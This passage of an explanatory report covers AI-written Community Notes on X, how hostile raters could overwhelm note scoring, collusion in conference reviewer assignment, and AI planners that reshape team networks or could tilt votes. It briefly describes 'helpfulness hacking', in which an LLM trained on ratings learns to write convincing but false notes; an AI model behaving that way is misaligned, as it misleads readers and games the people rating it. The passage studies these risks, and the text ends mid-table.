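A note that 80 per cent of one camp and 60 per cent of the other would call helpful has, by the earlier calculation, a helpfulness of 0.53 and a slant of 0.1, so X should publish it. If the system deleted any note whose first three raters all called it unhelpful, it would delete 2.7 per cent of notes like this one when the raters came at random from two camps of equal size, and 6.4 per cent when all three came from the less friendly camp. Such deletions would be rare, but they would affect one side's notes more than the other's if that side's opponents usually responded faster.

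The real Deletion Model has some protection against this, because it counts ratings separately for three groups of viewpoints and can give less weight to disapproval that comes from one side. This helps less with only three raters, because even when the two camps are equally large, all three raters will belong to the same camp a quarter of the time. Miller and colleagues report that the model's predictions improve as ratings come in, which is why deleting a note after only three or four ratings requires higher confidence.

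Early deletion also undoes part of the safeguard that Purnell describes. X keeps a note open when its support is one-sided, in case the other side later supports it too, and deleting the note removes that chance. The Community Writer can submit a revised note on the same post, and deleted notes still count against its quota, which creates some incentive not to delete too freely.

An outsider could measure how many good notes the Deletion Model deletes. The public data show when each volunteer rated each note, and the model's code is open. A researcher could run the model on the first few ratings of human-written notes that X eventually published, and count how many of those notes it would have deleted.

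Deletion also complicates comparisons between writers. Purnell calculated that, among notes that reached a verdict, 88.8 per cent of AI notes and 68.5 per cent of human notes were successful. That measure excludes notes without a verdict, so a writer can raise its score by deleting weak notes before volunteers reject them. Miller and colleagues avoid this by counting both deleted and rejected notes as low-quality outcomes.

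### One company in several roles

SpaceXAI runs the platform and the scoring, sets the rules for feeds and quotas, and operates the largest writer, the Community Writer. Miller and colleagues, who all work at SpaceXAI, stress that the Community Writer uses only the public interface and is subject to the same entry test, quotas and scoring as every other AI writer. That rules out the crudest favouritism, such as a hidden bonus for its notes.

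The company still writes the rules. It decided that doubling a hit rate from 10 to 20 per cent should multiply the quota by ten. Even if that rule applies to everyone equally, it best suits a writer with good models for predicting success. The company also decides which posts enter the feeds and which notes volunteers are notified about.

Some differences go beyond the programme's rules. One of the Community Writer's two writing models is a version of Grok that the company trained further on Community Notes data. Outside developers cannot build a close equivalent, because X forbids them to use its content to train or fine-tune a frontier model. They can use commercial models and train smaller ones for specific jobs.

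SpaceXAI could benefit from its picking model without changing any ratings. If one viral post made a false claim that flattered the company and another made a false claim that damaged it, the model could keep the damaging post and drop the flattering one. Volunteers would soon have a correction to approve for the damaging post but might have none for the flattering one. There is no evidence that this has happened. It could also happen by accident, if users asked for notes on one kind of post more often.

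The share of notes written by a few AI systems has grown quickly. By Purnell's count, AI writers produced 12.7 per cent of all notes in March 2026. In the first three weeks of May, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 per cent of the notes visible on X, according to the news site Indicator. It described the people behind them as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. In June the Community Writer alone reached 52 per cent. It runs several accounts, so some of the eight contributors probably belonged to the company. A mistake in one system, such as repeated use of an unreliable source, can now affect half of the programme's output.

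Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product and a co-author of the Community Writer paper, told Indicator that the growing number of AI notes on X shows that people value them. That is partly right, because volunteers had to approve each note. But the number also depends on how many notes the AI writers submit, so it could rise even if volunteers liked the average note slightly less than before.

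### Do the volunteers still decide?

Before the first AI writer joined, Li, De and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked for X, argued in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* that trust in the programme comes from who judges the notes, not who drafts them. On this view, AI can write any number of notes because a note appears only when people with different viewpoints approve it. X also publishes its scoring code and data for anyone to audit, and SpaceXAI has released the Community Writer's code and prompts. The prompt for the specially trained version of Grok explains relatively little of that model's behaviour, much of which comes from its training.

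Volunteers can veto AI notes, but only notes that exist, and the objections above mostly concern notes that the Community Writer never submits or soon deletes. In those cases, the programme is protected because any volunteer can write a note about any post. In June 2026, 30 per cent of posts with a published note had no AI note, even a deleted one.

This protection depends on people continuing to write. On 42 per cent of posts with a published note, only AI systems had proposed one. Miller and colleagues infer that volunteers saw the AI note, found it helpful and felt no need to write another. That may often be true, but some of these posts may not have interested any human writer, and on others someone may have started a note and given up when the AI one appeared. These explanations have different implications for what would happen if the AI writers stopped.

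Miller and colleagues also describe AI notes as an addition to human ones. They report that daily published notes rose by 86 per cent between September 2025 and September 2026. If the Community Writer still accounted for 52 per cent of notes in September 2026, as it did in June, everyone else published roughly 89 notes for every 100 published before AI writers arrived, a fall of 11 per cent. Human writers' output would have fallen further, since "everyone else" includes other AI systems.

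Even if the fall is real, AI writers may not have caused it. Truong and colleagues report that the share of authors still active six months after their first note had already dropped from 63 per cent in early 2023 to 44 per cent in late 2024. In a working paper described by Indicator, Zhou and Hou found that requests, contributors, notes and ratings all declined relative to their earlier trends after X introduced the Grok chatbot. In Purnell's data, human writers produced a fairly steady 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month through March 2026. This evidence neither confirms nor rules out the concern raised by Li, De and colleagues that people might lose interest if AI wrote most of the notes.

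Independent research shows more clearly how volunteers respond to AI notes. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months. Both had worked with X staff on the 2025 proposal, but their writer was separate from the company's. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings.

X published 13 per cent of the AI notes and 18 per cent of the human ones. But the feeds had delivered posts late, so the AI notes usually arrived after the human ones and collected a median of 22 ratings instead of 51. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had an average helpfulness score of 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. Raters praised the sources and neutral language of the AI notes more often than those of the human notes.

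The advantage varied with raters' politics, however. In one version of their analysis, centrist and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher on the scale from 0 to 1, while right-leaning raters scored them about 0.01 higher. All three groups found the AI notes acceptable. When raters found fault with a note, they called it unnecessary in 37 per cent of cases if AI had written it, compared with 26 per cent if not. They frequently did so because the AI system had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

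All these results measure approval, not accuracy. Li, De and colleagues warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which an LLM trained to earn good ratings learns to write notes that are convincing but wrong. Bridging offers limited protection because it filters out notes that please only one side, and a well-written false note that cites a respectable source could persuade both. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97 per cent of notes on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but it was published before AI writers joined the programme.

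### Hostile raters

If the raters are the final safeguard, it matters how easily a hostile minority could overwhelm them. Truong and colleagues tested this by running X's open-source algorithm on 20,000 simulated notes, with about 1.8 million ratings from 10,750 simulated raters. They set the true helpfulness of each note themselves, so they could count the algorithm's mistakes.

They then made some raters hostile. These raters rated weak notes normally but reversed their ratings of notes that deserved publication, without coordinating with each other. When about 12 per cent of raters did this consistently, the system published only unhelpful notes.

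The collapse is sudden because of a filter that normally protects the algorithm. X ignores raters if fewer than two-thirds of their ratings match the final verdicts. While hostile raters are few, most of their ratings don't match, so the filter removes them. Once they make up around 12 per cent of raters, they can change enough verdicts to meet the two-thirds threshold, and the filter lets them stay.

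In another test, a coordinated group of hostile raters targeted only helpful notes with a particular slant. When the group made up about 20 per cent of raters, it suppressed all of these notes and left notes with the opposite slant almost unaffected. When the honest raters were polarised, or mostly rated notes from one side, as few as 5 per cent of raters could suppress 90 per cent of the targeted notes.

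The simulation shows that the basic algorithm has a breaking point, but these percentages do not show how close X is to it. In the simulation, hostile raters were a random sample of all raters and could tell which notes were helpful, and each person's biases were reduced to a single number. Twelve per cent of the 1.15 million raters in X's 2025 data would be about 138,000 accounts, far more than most campaigns could organise. But real attackers could all rate the same few notes, where a few dozen accounts might outnumber everyone else.

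Truong and colleagues used code from June 2025, before AI writers joined, and the new layer may be easier to attack. A group that wanted to stop a note by the Community Writer could try to supply the note's first five ratings so that the Deletion Model would remove it. It could also try to reduce a rival AI writer's quota, because the published rules limit a writer to five notes a day if volunteers reject three of its last five notes that reached a verdict. Neither attack has been documented, and both would have to get past the separate counts for different viewpoints, but they would require far fewer accounts than 12 per cent of all raters.

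The current algorithm adjusts for raters' viewpoints but otherwise gives all raters equal influence over a note's helpfulness score. Goyal and colleagues propose adding a weight for each rater, which is higher when that person's past ratings closely match the helpfulness of notes as estimated from everyone's ratings. They tested this on 45 million real ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. On notes with many ratings, their algorithm needed 26 to 40 per cent fewer ratings than the current one to reach the same accuracy, and simulated attacks changed its scores much less.

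This would save volunteers' attention without avoiding difficult posts or deleting notes early. It would also give more power to people who tend to agree with the eventual consensus. Most of the time they are probably the careful raters. But if a specialist keeps spotting errors that both sides miss, the algorithm would treat them as unreliable and reduce their influence over exactly the polished but mistaken notes that bridging cannot catch.

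## Assigning reviewers to papers at scientific conferences

Reviewers at a large computer science conference read the papers that matching software assigns them, whereas volunteers on X can choose which notes to rate. Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences. A few researchers review each submission, and the organisers use their reports to accept or reject it. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). A NeurIPS fact sheet (2025) lists 21,921 technical reviewers and 5,290 accepted papers.

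Large conferences have too many papers and reviewers for anyone to match by hand. The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had 22,495 papers and 24,854 reviewers, or about 559 million possible pairs. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026* that their software finished each phase of the assignment in under 30 minutes. The programme chairs, who run the review process, operate the software and choose what it maximises.

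### How the software scores and matches

The software first gives every reviewer-paper pair a similarity score, a prediction of how well that reviewer would review that paper. Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies*, list three usual inputs to this score: the text of the paper and of the reviewer's past work, the subject areas that authors and reviewers select, and the reviewer's bids, in which reviewers say how much they would like to review particular papers.

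Many AI conferences compare texts with SPECTER, a model that turns a paper's title and abstract into an embedding. Its developers trained it to place papers close together when one cites the other. The software compares a submission with each of a reviewer's recent papers, often the last ten, and takes either the average or the highest similarity score.

AAAI 2026 combined the text score with the bid by raising the text score to a power:

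similarity = (text score)^b

| Reviewer's bid | b | Similarity if the text score is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Eager | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| Willing | 0.4 | 0.76 |
| In a pinch | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| No bid | 1 | 0.50 |
| Not willing | 20 | 0.000001 |

A reviewer who bids eagerly and has a text score of 0.5 therefore ranks above someone with a text score of 0.8 who did not bid. NeurIPS 2024 added the text and bid scores instead. Xu, Fang and colleagues (2024), who ran that assignment, found that some reviewers had received papers with no measurable link to their past work because they had bid "Very High". Saveski and colleagues note that chairs generally pick such a formula by hand and check it by looking at a few of the resulting matches.

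The software then looks for the assignment with the highest total similarity:

maximise Σ S(p,r) · x(p,r), summed over all papers p and reviewers r

- S(p,r) is the similarity between paper p and reviewer r.
- x(p,r) is 1 if reviewer r receives paper p, and 0 otherwise.
- For each paper, the x values must add up to ℓ, the number of reviewers it needs.
- For each reviewer, they must add up to no more than k, the most papers that person can take.
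- x(p,r) must be 0 if the reviewer has a conflict of interest, such as a recent joint paper with an author.

Conferences commonly assign three reviewers to each paper and at most six papers to each reviewer. Choosing the best assignment within such limits is a linear programme, a standard type of problem that computers can solve exactly even when it is very large.

### Why the choice of reviewers matters

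With only three reports per paper, replacing one reviewer can change the decision. Suppose 30 per cent of qualified reviewers object to a new method on principle and would reject any paper that uses it, while the others would accept. If the software drew three reviewers at random and the majority decided, the paper would fail 22 per cent of the time. If the objectors bid more eagerly to review it and made up half of the likely reviewers, the same paper would fail 50 per cent of the time, even though nobody's opinion of it had changed.

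Real decisions are less mechanical because area chairs, the senior researchers who each oversee a group of papers, weigh the arguments. But according to the NeurIPS (2026) main-track handbook, area chairs rarely overrule a unanimous assessment. AAAI 2026 could reject a paper after overwhelmingly negative first-phase reviews, before additional reviewers saw it.

Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, quote the computer scientist John Langford's warning that if two or three people out of hundreds dislike a line of research, they can bid for every paper on it, write terrible reviews and keep it out of print indefinitely. Jecmen and colleagues call this "torpedo reviewing".

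### Collusion between authors and reviewers

Investigators have found rings of authors and reviewers at several computer science conferences who arranged to review each other's papers favourably. Jecmen and colleagues simulated one dishonest bidder, using text scores reconstructed from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The reviewer ranked eighth by text score for a paper was never assigned it without bidding, but could guarantee the assignment by bidding strategically. Even the reviewer ranked 100th succeeded more than a quarter of the time.

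Some venues, including CVPR, a major computer vision conference, responded by abolishing bids, but text scores can also be manipulated. Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah (2024) tested this on NeurIPS 2023 data in *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions*. Without any bids, an author and a reviewer working together could move the reviewer from 101st place to the top five for the author's paper about 92 per cent of the time. A top-five place makes the assignment much more likely but does not guarantee it, since other papers compete for the same reviewer.

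Such manipulation is hard to prove. Hsieh and colleagues showed researchers both manipulated and ordinary abstracts. The researchers complained more often about the manipulated ones, but they also complained about some of the ordinary ones. The conference platform involved has since added safeguards, which at least one major AI conference has used. Removing bids would also take away honest reviewers' say in what they read.

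### Capping the chance of any match

Randomised assignment limits what colluders can gain, even if nobody has identified them. In Jecmen and colleagues' method, the chairs set a maximum probability, q, that a given reviewer receives a given paper. In the formula, x(p,r) becomes a probability between 0 and q instead of a yes or no. The software finds the probabilities with the highest expected similarity, then uses them to draw an assignment that keeps everyone within their workload limits.

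Take three papers and three reviewers, with one paper each:

| | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Paper B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Paper C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Without randomisation, every paper goes to its best match and total similarity is 3 × 0.9 = 2.7. If q is 0.5, each paper can go to its best match only half the time. The expected total is then 3 × (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 2.25, a loss of 17 per cent. The software could implement this with one coin toss, where heads gives every paper its best match, for a total of 2.7, and tails moves every paper one reviewer to the right, for a total of 1.8.

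The loss is smaller at a real conference because a paper usually has several good reviewers. With the same cap of 0.5, Jecmen and colleagues kept 90.8 per cent of the maximum similarity on the ICLR data, covering 911 papers and 2,435 reviewers. NeurIPS first used randomised assignment in 2024 and kept 98 per cent, but its cap was 0.90, so a colluder could still have had a nine in ten chance of getting the target paper.

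A cap of 0.5 is more useful, but a pair of colluders who try at four conferences could still succeed at least once with a probability of up to 94 per cent. Each time they succeed, two other reviewers can outvote them, unless those reviewers are also involved. Jecmen and colleagues proved that finding the best assignment under arbitrary limits on which reviewers may appear together is computationally intractable. Keeping members of the same group apart, such as colleagues at one university, is much easier. On the ICLR data, doing so for randomly chosen groups of 15 did not reduce similarity any further.

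AAAI 2026 combined randomisation with penalties for suspicious patterns and kept 97.2 per cent of the maximum similarity between reviewers and papers in its first phase. The standard method would have produced 950 cases in which two reviewers bid on each other's papers and received them, while the new method produced none. It also cut the number of pairs of past co-authors reviewing the same paper from 1,028 to 158. Most of the 950 cases may have been innocent, since two specialists in a small field naturally want to read each other's work, but it is reasonable to separate them anyway because the method reduces similarity so little.

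The cap alone makes assignments less random than they could usefully be. In the three-by-three example, the software could give each paper its best match half of the time and each of the other two reviewers a quarter of the time. Expected similarity would still be 2.25, but each paper would have three possible reviewers instead of two. *A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment* (Xu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method that favours this more even spread by giving less credit for each further increase in a pair's probability. When NeurIPS adopted it in 2024, the number of possible reviewer-paper pairs rose from 62,916 to 191,266.

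### Estimating the effect of a rule nobody used

Organisers normally see only the reviews produced by their own assignment rule. They could run two rules side by side, but experiments on peer review take a lot of work, and some at NeurIPS required many extra reviews. Saveski and colleagues realised that randomised assignment already provides much of the information needed to compare rules, because it gives some papers the reviewers that another rule would have assigned.

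Suppose a conference has 1,000 papers and gives each one, by coin toss, either to the reviewer with the best text score or to the most eager bidder. Afterwards, reviewers rate their own expertise on the paper from 1 to 5. The 500 text-matched reviewers average 3.8 and the 500 bidders average 3.4, so the conference as a whole averages 3.6. The organisers want to know what would have happened if 80 per cent of papers had gone to the best text match. They can weight each review by how much more or less likely the new rule would have made it:

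estimated quality = (1/N) Σ Y · (probability under the new rule / probability under the rule used)

Here N is the number of reviews and Y is each review's rating. A text-matched review gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and a bidder's review gets 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The estimate is (500 × 1.6 × 3.8 + 500 × 0.4 × 3.4) / 1,000 = 3.72. No paper had to be reviewed again.

The estimate is valid only if every pair that the new rule might choose had some chance of occurring under the old one. If the conference never sent papers to reviewers who had not bid on them, its data cannot directly show how well those reviewers would have done. Small chances also cause trouble, because a few odd reviews could then dominate the result. A pair with a 5 per cent chance under the old rule and a 100 per cent chance under the new one, for example, gets a weight of 20.

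The calculation also assumes that a review's quality does not depend on who else reviews the paper or what else the reviewer has to read. The first assumption is fairly safe, since reviewers usually cannot see each other's reports until they have submitted their own. The second is weaker, because a paper may seem easier or harder depending on the other papers assigned to the reviewer.

Missing reviews can also bias the estimate. Saveski and colleagues assumed that people who submitted nothing were simply busy. But someone who submits three reviews out of four may have skipped the paper they understood least, so the researchers calculated results using the worst and best possible ratings for the missing review. They did the same for pairs that could not have occurred. To narrow the ranges, they sometimes assumed that a pair with better scores on every ingredient would produce a review at least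 as good. Among the observed pairs where they could check this assumption, it held only 76 to 80 per cent of the time for self-rated expertise.

They applied the method to a 2021 privacy workshop with 95 papers and to AAAI 2022, where the software matched 8,450 papers with 3,145 senior reviewers. In both cases, randomisation barely reduced reviewers' self-rated expertise. They also concluded that giving more weight to text improves reviews. The workshop data support this well for moderately higher weights. The AAAI evidence is weaker, because it compared text with subject areas and the benefit of raising the text weight much further was unclear. More weight on positive bids might have helped slightly there, so the study does not make a case for abolishing bids.

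Self-rated expertise is also an incomplete measure of a good review. A torpedo reviewer may know the subject very well and report this honestly.

The probabilities must describe the lottery that the organisers actually held. For NeurIPS 2024, Xu and colleagues ran four versions of the settings and drew three assignments from each, and the programme committee chose one of the twelve after seeing their statistics. A reviewer-paper pair with a 10 per cent chance in every draw would have a 72 per cent chance of appearing in at least one of the twelve. There is no sign that anyone chose a draw to favour a particular pair, and the team ran the algorithm on anonymised data. Committing in advance to use the first draw would remove the opportunity to do so and keep the probabilities accurate.

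Outsiders could make these estimates if conferences published their data, but the data might reveal who reviewed which paper. If assignment probabilities were capped at 0.5, nobody could use the published probabilities to identify a reviewer with more than 50 per cent confidence. At NeurIPS 2024, the most likely reviewer for a paper had, on average, an 86 per cent chance of being assigned it. Stronger randomisation would therefore make the system easier to audit as well as harder to manipulate.

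### What a high similarity score leaves out

Chairs need enough competent reviews by the deadline, and maximizing total similarity serves that aim reasonably well. Reviewers also benefit because their bids count directly. At AAAI 2026, more than half of the 16,010 reviewers who made at least one positive bid received only papers they had bid on. Saveski and colleagues suggest that people may be more willing to review again if they get papers they asked for. Authors have the most at stake, but they cannot bid and can influence the match only through what they write and the subject areas they choose.

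Maximising a total can also leave one paper badly served. Suppose a mainstream paper and an unusual one compete for the same two reviewers, who can take one paper each:

| | Mainstream paper | Unusual paper |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Reviewer 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The software gives the mainstream paper to Reviewer 1, for a total score of 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2. Swapping the reviewers would lower the total to 1.1, but the unusual paper would get a reviewer at 0.5 and the mainstream paper would still get one at 0.6. One version of Jecmen and colleagues' method would choose the swap, because it maximises the score of the worst-matched paper. NeurIPS 2024 used a milder protection, which stopped randomisation from adding poor matches.

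Scoring each reviewer separately can also leave an interdisciplinary paper without a reviewer from one of its fields. For a paper that applies machine learning to bird migration, dozens of machine learning researchers might score 0.7 and the best ecologist 0.6, so all three places would go to machine learning researchers. Their combined score would be high, but they might all miss an ecological error, such as counting the birds in the wrong season.

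Chairs can correct this. In *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment*, the technical paper behind the AAAI system, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) add a reward for each different group among a paper's reviewers, where groups can be fields, regions or levels of seniority. With a reward of 0.15 per field, two machine learning researchers and the ecologist would score 2.0 + 0.30 = 2.30, ahead of 2.1 + 0.15 = 2.25 for three machine learning researchers. AAAI 2026 used regions, which makes collusion harder but doesn't improve the ecologist's chance of being assigned. In a test on AAAI data, dropping the reward for regions raised total similarity by only 0.8 per cent. A reward for different fields would probably reduce total similarity more, since reviewers from a second field tend to have lower text scores.

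The evidence that matching disadvantages small fields is mixed. At AAAI 2026, subjects with more submissions had slightly higher similarity scores. Cui and colleagues attribute this to larger pools of suitable reviewers. Xu and colleagues found no such difference at NeurIPS 2024. Neither result shows whether the matching affected which papers were accepted. NeurIPS warns area chairs in its handbook that reviewers often treat unfashionable subjects unfairly, and asks them to counter the bias. It also lets authors label a paper as a high-risk idea with preliminary results, so that reviewers judge it by suitable standards. These measures apply only after the software has chosen the reviewers.

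### Language models as matchers and reviewers

LLMs might recognise expertise that a single text-similarity score misses. In *Beyond Paper-to-Paper*, Pan, Ning and colleagues (2026) argue that similarity to past papers is often insufficient, and use LLMs to build an explicit profile of each reviewer. *MERIT* (2026) describes a system that lists the expertise each paper needs. An LLM judge uses this list to train a model that assesses reviewers, and the researchers then transfer that model's predictions to a faster one that can handle a whole conference.

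For the bird paper, such a list could include field ecology as a separate requirement, or it could contain four points about machine learning and one about birds, in which case the ecologist would again not be selected. Chairs can at least read and correct a list of criteria, which they cannot do with an embedding. With 20,000 lists, they would only have time to check a sample.

*AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI in scientific work, considers matching reviewers to papers a more appropriate use of AI than writing reviews because it assists the process without replacing expert judgment. The software still chooses which experts judge each paper, even though it doesn't replace their judgment in any one review. The survey also calls for human oversight, especially in interdisciplinary areas, where shared keywords can mislead.

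The shortage of reviewers makes all of this harder. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for conferences on language technology, received 10,518 papers in January 2026 and 17,087 in May, while its pool of reviewers grew only from 8,633 to 10,636 (ACL Rolling Review, *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle*, 2026). At three reviews per paper, the average load would rise from 3.7 papers to 4.8. The chairs of ICML, another large conference, blame part of the burden on authors who submit many small variations of the same work, a problem that generative AI has worsened (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, 2026). About 20 per cent of submissions to ICLR 2026 had no author among the reviewers. For 2027, ICLR allows each author at most one paper without a qualified reviewer among its authors. With fewer good alternatives for each paper, randomisation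 and diversity rules will reduce the similarity between reviewers and papers more than they did in earlier tests.

Some reviewers already use LLMs to write their reports. ICLR (2026) required people to disclose any such use and flagged reviews that an LLM had probably generated. NeurIPS planned an experiment for 2026 in which reviewers could use an approved LLM on some of their papers but not others. Area chairs would assess the reviews without knowing which kind they were reading, according to NeurIPS's *ai reviewing experiment*.

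If LLMs supply much of the content of reviews, choosing different reviewers may no longer produce independent opinions. Three reviewers from different countries who all ask the same model for a paper's weaknesses may submit the same list, and an area chair could mistake this for agreement among experts. Rating reviews individually would not reveal the problem, since each might be good by itself. NeurIPS could check whether reviews of the same paper are more alike when the reviewers used the LLM.

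## AI that assigns partners and tasks within teams

An AI system that chooses partners within a team can change how members behave, because people react to those around them. A system that divides up the team's work can limit what each member knows about the whole project. By contrast, software that matches reviewers to conference papers affects which opinions a paper gets but not how the reviewers treat each other, because they write their reports separately.

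### A planner that rearranges partners

In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (2023), McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues had groups of 16 people play 15 rounds of a game for real money. A network linked each player to some of the others, called neighbours, and in every round players chose to cooperate or defect. Cooperating cost a player 0.05 units per neighbour and gave each neighbour 0.10. A player with four neighbours, all cooperating, therefore earned 0.40 by defecting and 0.20 by cooperating, but if everyone defected, nobody earned anything.

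An AI planner used the whole network and every player's latest choice to recommend links to make or break. Players could accept or reject each recommendation. The planner predates today's LLM agents and did not process language. It learned by trial and error over up to 50 million rounds with simulated players, whose behaviour the researchers had fitted to data from real groups. Its objective combined the players' earnings with a measure of the quality of its recommendations.

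| Who changed the links | Participants | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 176 | 42.8% |
| A planner that picked links at random | 208 | 57.0% |
| A rule that grouped cooperators together | 176 | 61.2% |
| The trained planner | 208 | 77.7% |

Cooperation averaged 69.5 per cent in the first round, so it rose only under the trained planner.

The planner almost always recommended linking two cooperators and separating two defectors. It recommended links between defectors and cooperators more often early on. The average defector received 1.4 such recommendations per round in the first four rounds and 0.9 in the last four. Defectors ended up at the edge of the network with a few neighbours, nearly all cooperators, whereas earlier methods had tried to isolate them.

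Defectors still earned at least as much as cooperators on average, so the planner did not work by making defection unprofitable. Having fewer neighbours reduces the temptation to defect, since a player gains 0.10 by defecting on two cooperating neighbours and 0.20 by defecting on four. McKee and colleagues think a preference for fairness and a desire to conform probably mattered too.

The researchers then replaced the neural network with a short table of probabilities based only on the two players' latest choices and the round number. This simple planner recommended cutting a link between a cooperator and a defector 4.8 per cent of the time in the first round and 72.2 per cent in the last. With 224 new participants, it raised cooperation about as much as the neural network had. An operator could publish the whole strategy on one page, which would make it much easier to audit. Two other planners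 created many links regardless of players' choices, and cooperation fell under both.

A central planner may not be necessary. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, added bots with only local knowledge to networks with 1,024 human players. When the bots intervened in people's choice of partners, cooperation rose from 60.4 to 79.4 per cent. McKee and colleagues modelled their grouping rule on this earlier work, but cooperation fell under it, so the effect seems to depend on details of the set-up. Workplaces have more basic differences from both experiments, because colleagues know each other and seldom face such a clear choice between helping and not helping.

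The planner's objective largely matched the players' interests, since more cooperation meant more money for the group. But the planner gave some players far more contacts than others. Cooperators made up 96.7 per cent of the densely connected core of the network. If such a group had to make a decision, the opinions of people in the core would reach the most members.

### How the same lever can tilt a vote

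In *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions*, Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues (2019) tested how the arrangement of contacts affects a vote. They assigned 24 players to two parties of 12 and gave them four minutes to settle on their votes. If a party won at least 60 per cent, each of its members earned $2 and each opponent earned $0.50. If neither party did, nobody earned anything. Players could change their minds as they watched a poll of how some of the others intended to vote. A player whose poll pointed to defeat had a reason to vote for the other party and take the $0.50.

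A smaller example shows how the choice of polls can favour one side. Eight colleagues must choose between two plans. A1 to A4 prefer plan A, and B1 to B4 prefer plan B. A coordinator shows each colleague the current intentions of three others.

| Member | Whose intentions the member sees | Majority in view |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | A2, A3, B3 | Plan A, 2–1 |
| A2 | A3, A4, B4 | Plan A, 2–1 |
| A3 | A1, A4, B1 | Plan A, 2–1 |
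| A4 | A1, A2, B2 | Plan A, 2–1 |
| B1 | A1, A2, B3 | Plan A, 2–1 |
| B2 | A3, A4, B4 | Plan A, 2–1 |
| B3 | B1, B2, B4 | Plan B, 3–0 |
| B4 | B1, B2, B3 | Plan B, 3–0 |

Each member sees three others and is seen by three others. The information is accurate and the camps are equal in size, but six of the eight members see a majority for plan A. If members follow the majority they see, B1 and B2 switch to plan A first. B3 and B4 then see two of their three contacts supporting plan A, so they switch too. Swapping the two camps' places in the table would produce a unanimous vote for plan B.

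Stewart and colleagues measure this advantage with a score for each player, called influence assortment:

a = Δ if Δ is at least 1/2, and a = −(1 − Δ) otherwise

Δ is the share of a player's poll that comes from the player's own party. All four A members have Δ = 2/3, so their average score is 0.67. B1 and B2 score −0.67 each, while B3 and B4 score 1 each, for an average of 0.17. The influence gap, the difference between these averages, is 0.5 in favour of plan A. Camp B wastes much of its influence on B3 and B4, who already agree with it.

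The researchers tested a gap of the same size with real players, who did not always behave as the hypothetical ones did. The favoured party won 57 per cent of the vote on average and as much as 67 per cent in individual games. It also reached the 60 per cent threshold more often than its opponents. When both parties saw mostly their own members, neither gained an advantage, but only 15 per cent of games reached a decision, compared with 55 per cent when everyone saw a balanced poll.

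Choosing who is connected to whom can therefore tilt a vote as well as raise cooperation. The two experiments used different games, and nobody has retrained McKee and colleagues' planner to favour a party. McKee and colleagues' participants could also refuse a link, while Stewart and colleagues' players had to accept the poll they were given. But an operator who wanted to favour one camp would need to change only the planner's objective, from the group's earnings to that camp's share of the vote. A planner could also favour one camp by accident. If a team's most cooperative members happened to prefer plan A, putting them at the centre of the network would spread their opinion more widely.

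Choosing links at random would prevent deliberate favouritism, but random links did much less for cooperation than the trained planner did. A team could instead let the planner choose partners for daily work and show everyone the full count before any vote, so that all eight colleagues would see a 4–4 split.

An auditor who only checked that everyone had equal exposure would miss the bias in the example. The gap is easy to calculate from a complete map of who sees whom and a list of members' preferences, but it is harder to certify a network as safe before anyone knows what the members will disagree about. *On the graph theory of majority illusions* is about networks in which people's contacts give them a false impression of what most of the group thinks. Deciding whether some spread of opinions could mislead more than a given share of members is NP-complete when that share is above half,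 so no known method solves every large case quickly.

### An AI manager that divides the work

*Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Manager Agent" with much broader powers than a planner that only suggests contacts. A client gives the agent a goal, such as producing a quarterly report, and the agent breaks it into tasks, assigns them to people and AI agents, checks progress and changes the plan when something goes wrong. The client keeps control of the overall aims but does not approve each step.

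Masters and colleagues, who work at the London company DeepFlow, model this as a partially observable stochastic game. Several participants act at once, chance affects the results, and nobody necessarily sees everything. At any moment, the state of the project is

s = ⟨G, W, C, X, U⟩

- G is the graph of tasks, which records which ones must wait for others.
- W is the set of workers, with their skills, availability, current assignments and costs.
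- C contains the messages between participants.
- X contains the documents, code and other work produced so far.
- U is the set of weights that the client gives to cost, speed, quality and other priorities.

The manager can inspect work, add, remove or split tasks, assign them and send messages. It sees the task graph and the chat history but may have to guess at U. Workers may see only their own tasks and messages. The manager's reward depends on U, with penalties for breaking rules, so it serves the client. Workers have their own rewards.

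Masters and colleagues consider a Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium as one possible solution. In such an equilibrium, no participant can do better by changing only their own behaviour, and no other arrangement would help one participant without hurting another. The team would be stable and efficient, but not necessarily fair. For example, one employee could be left with all the tedious work if giving them a better share would make a colleague slightly worse off.

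The researchers tested the idea on 20 simulated projects, including marketing campaigns and contract negotiations. GPT-5 acted as the manager in three different ways.

| How GPT-5 managed the project | Goal completion | Adherence to constraints |
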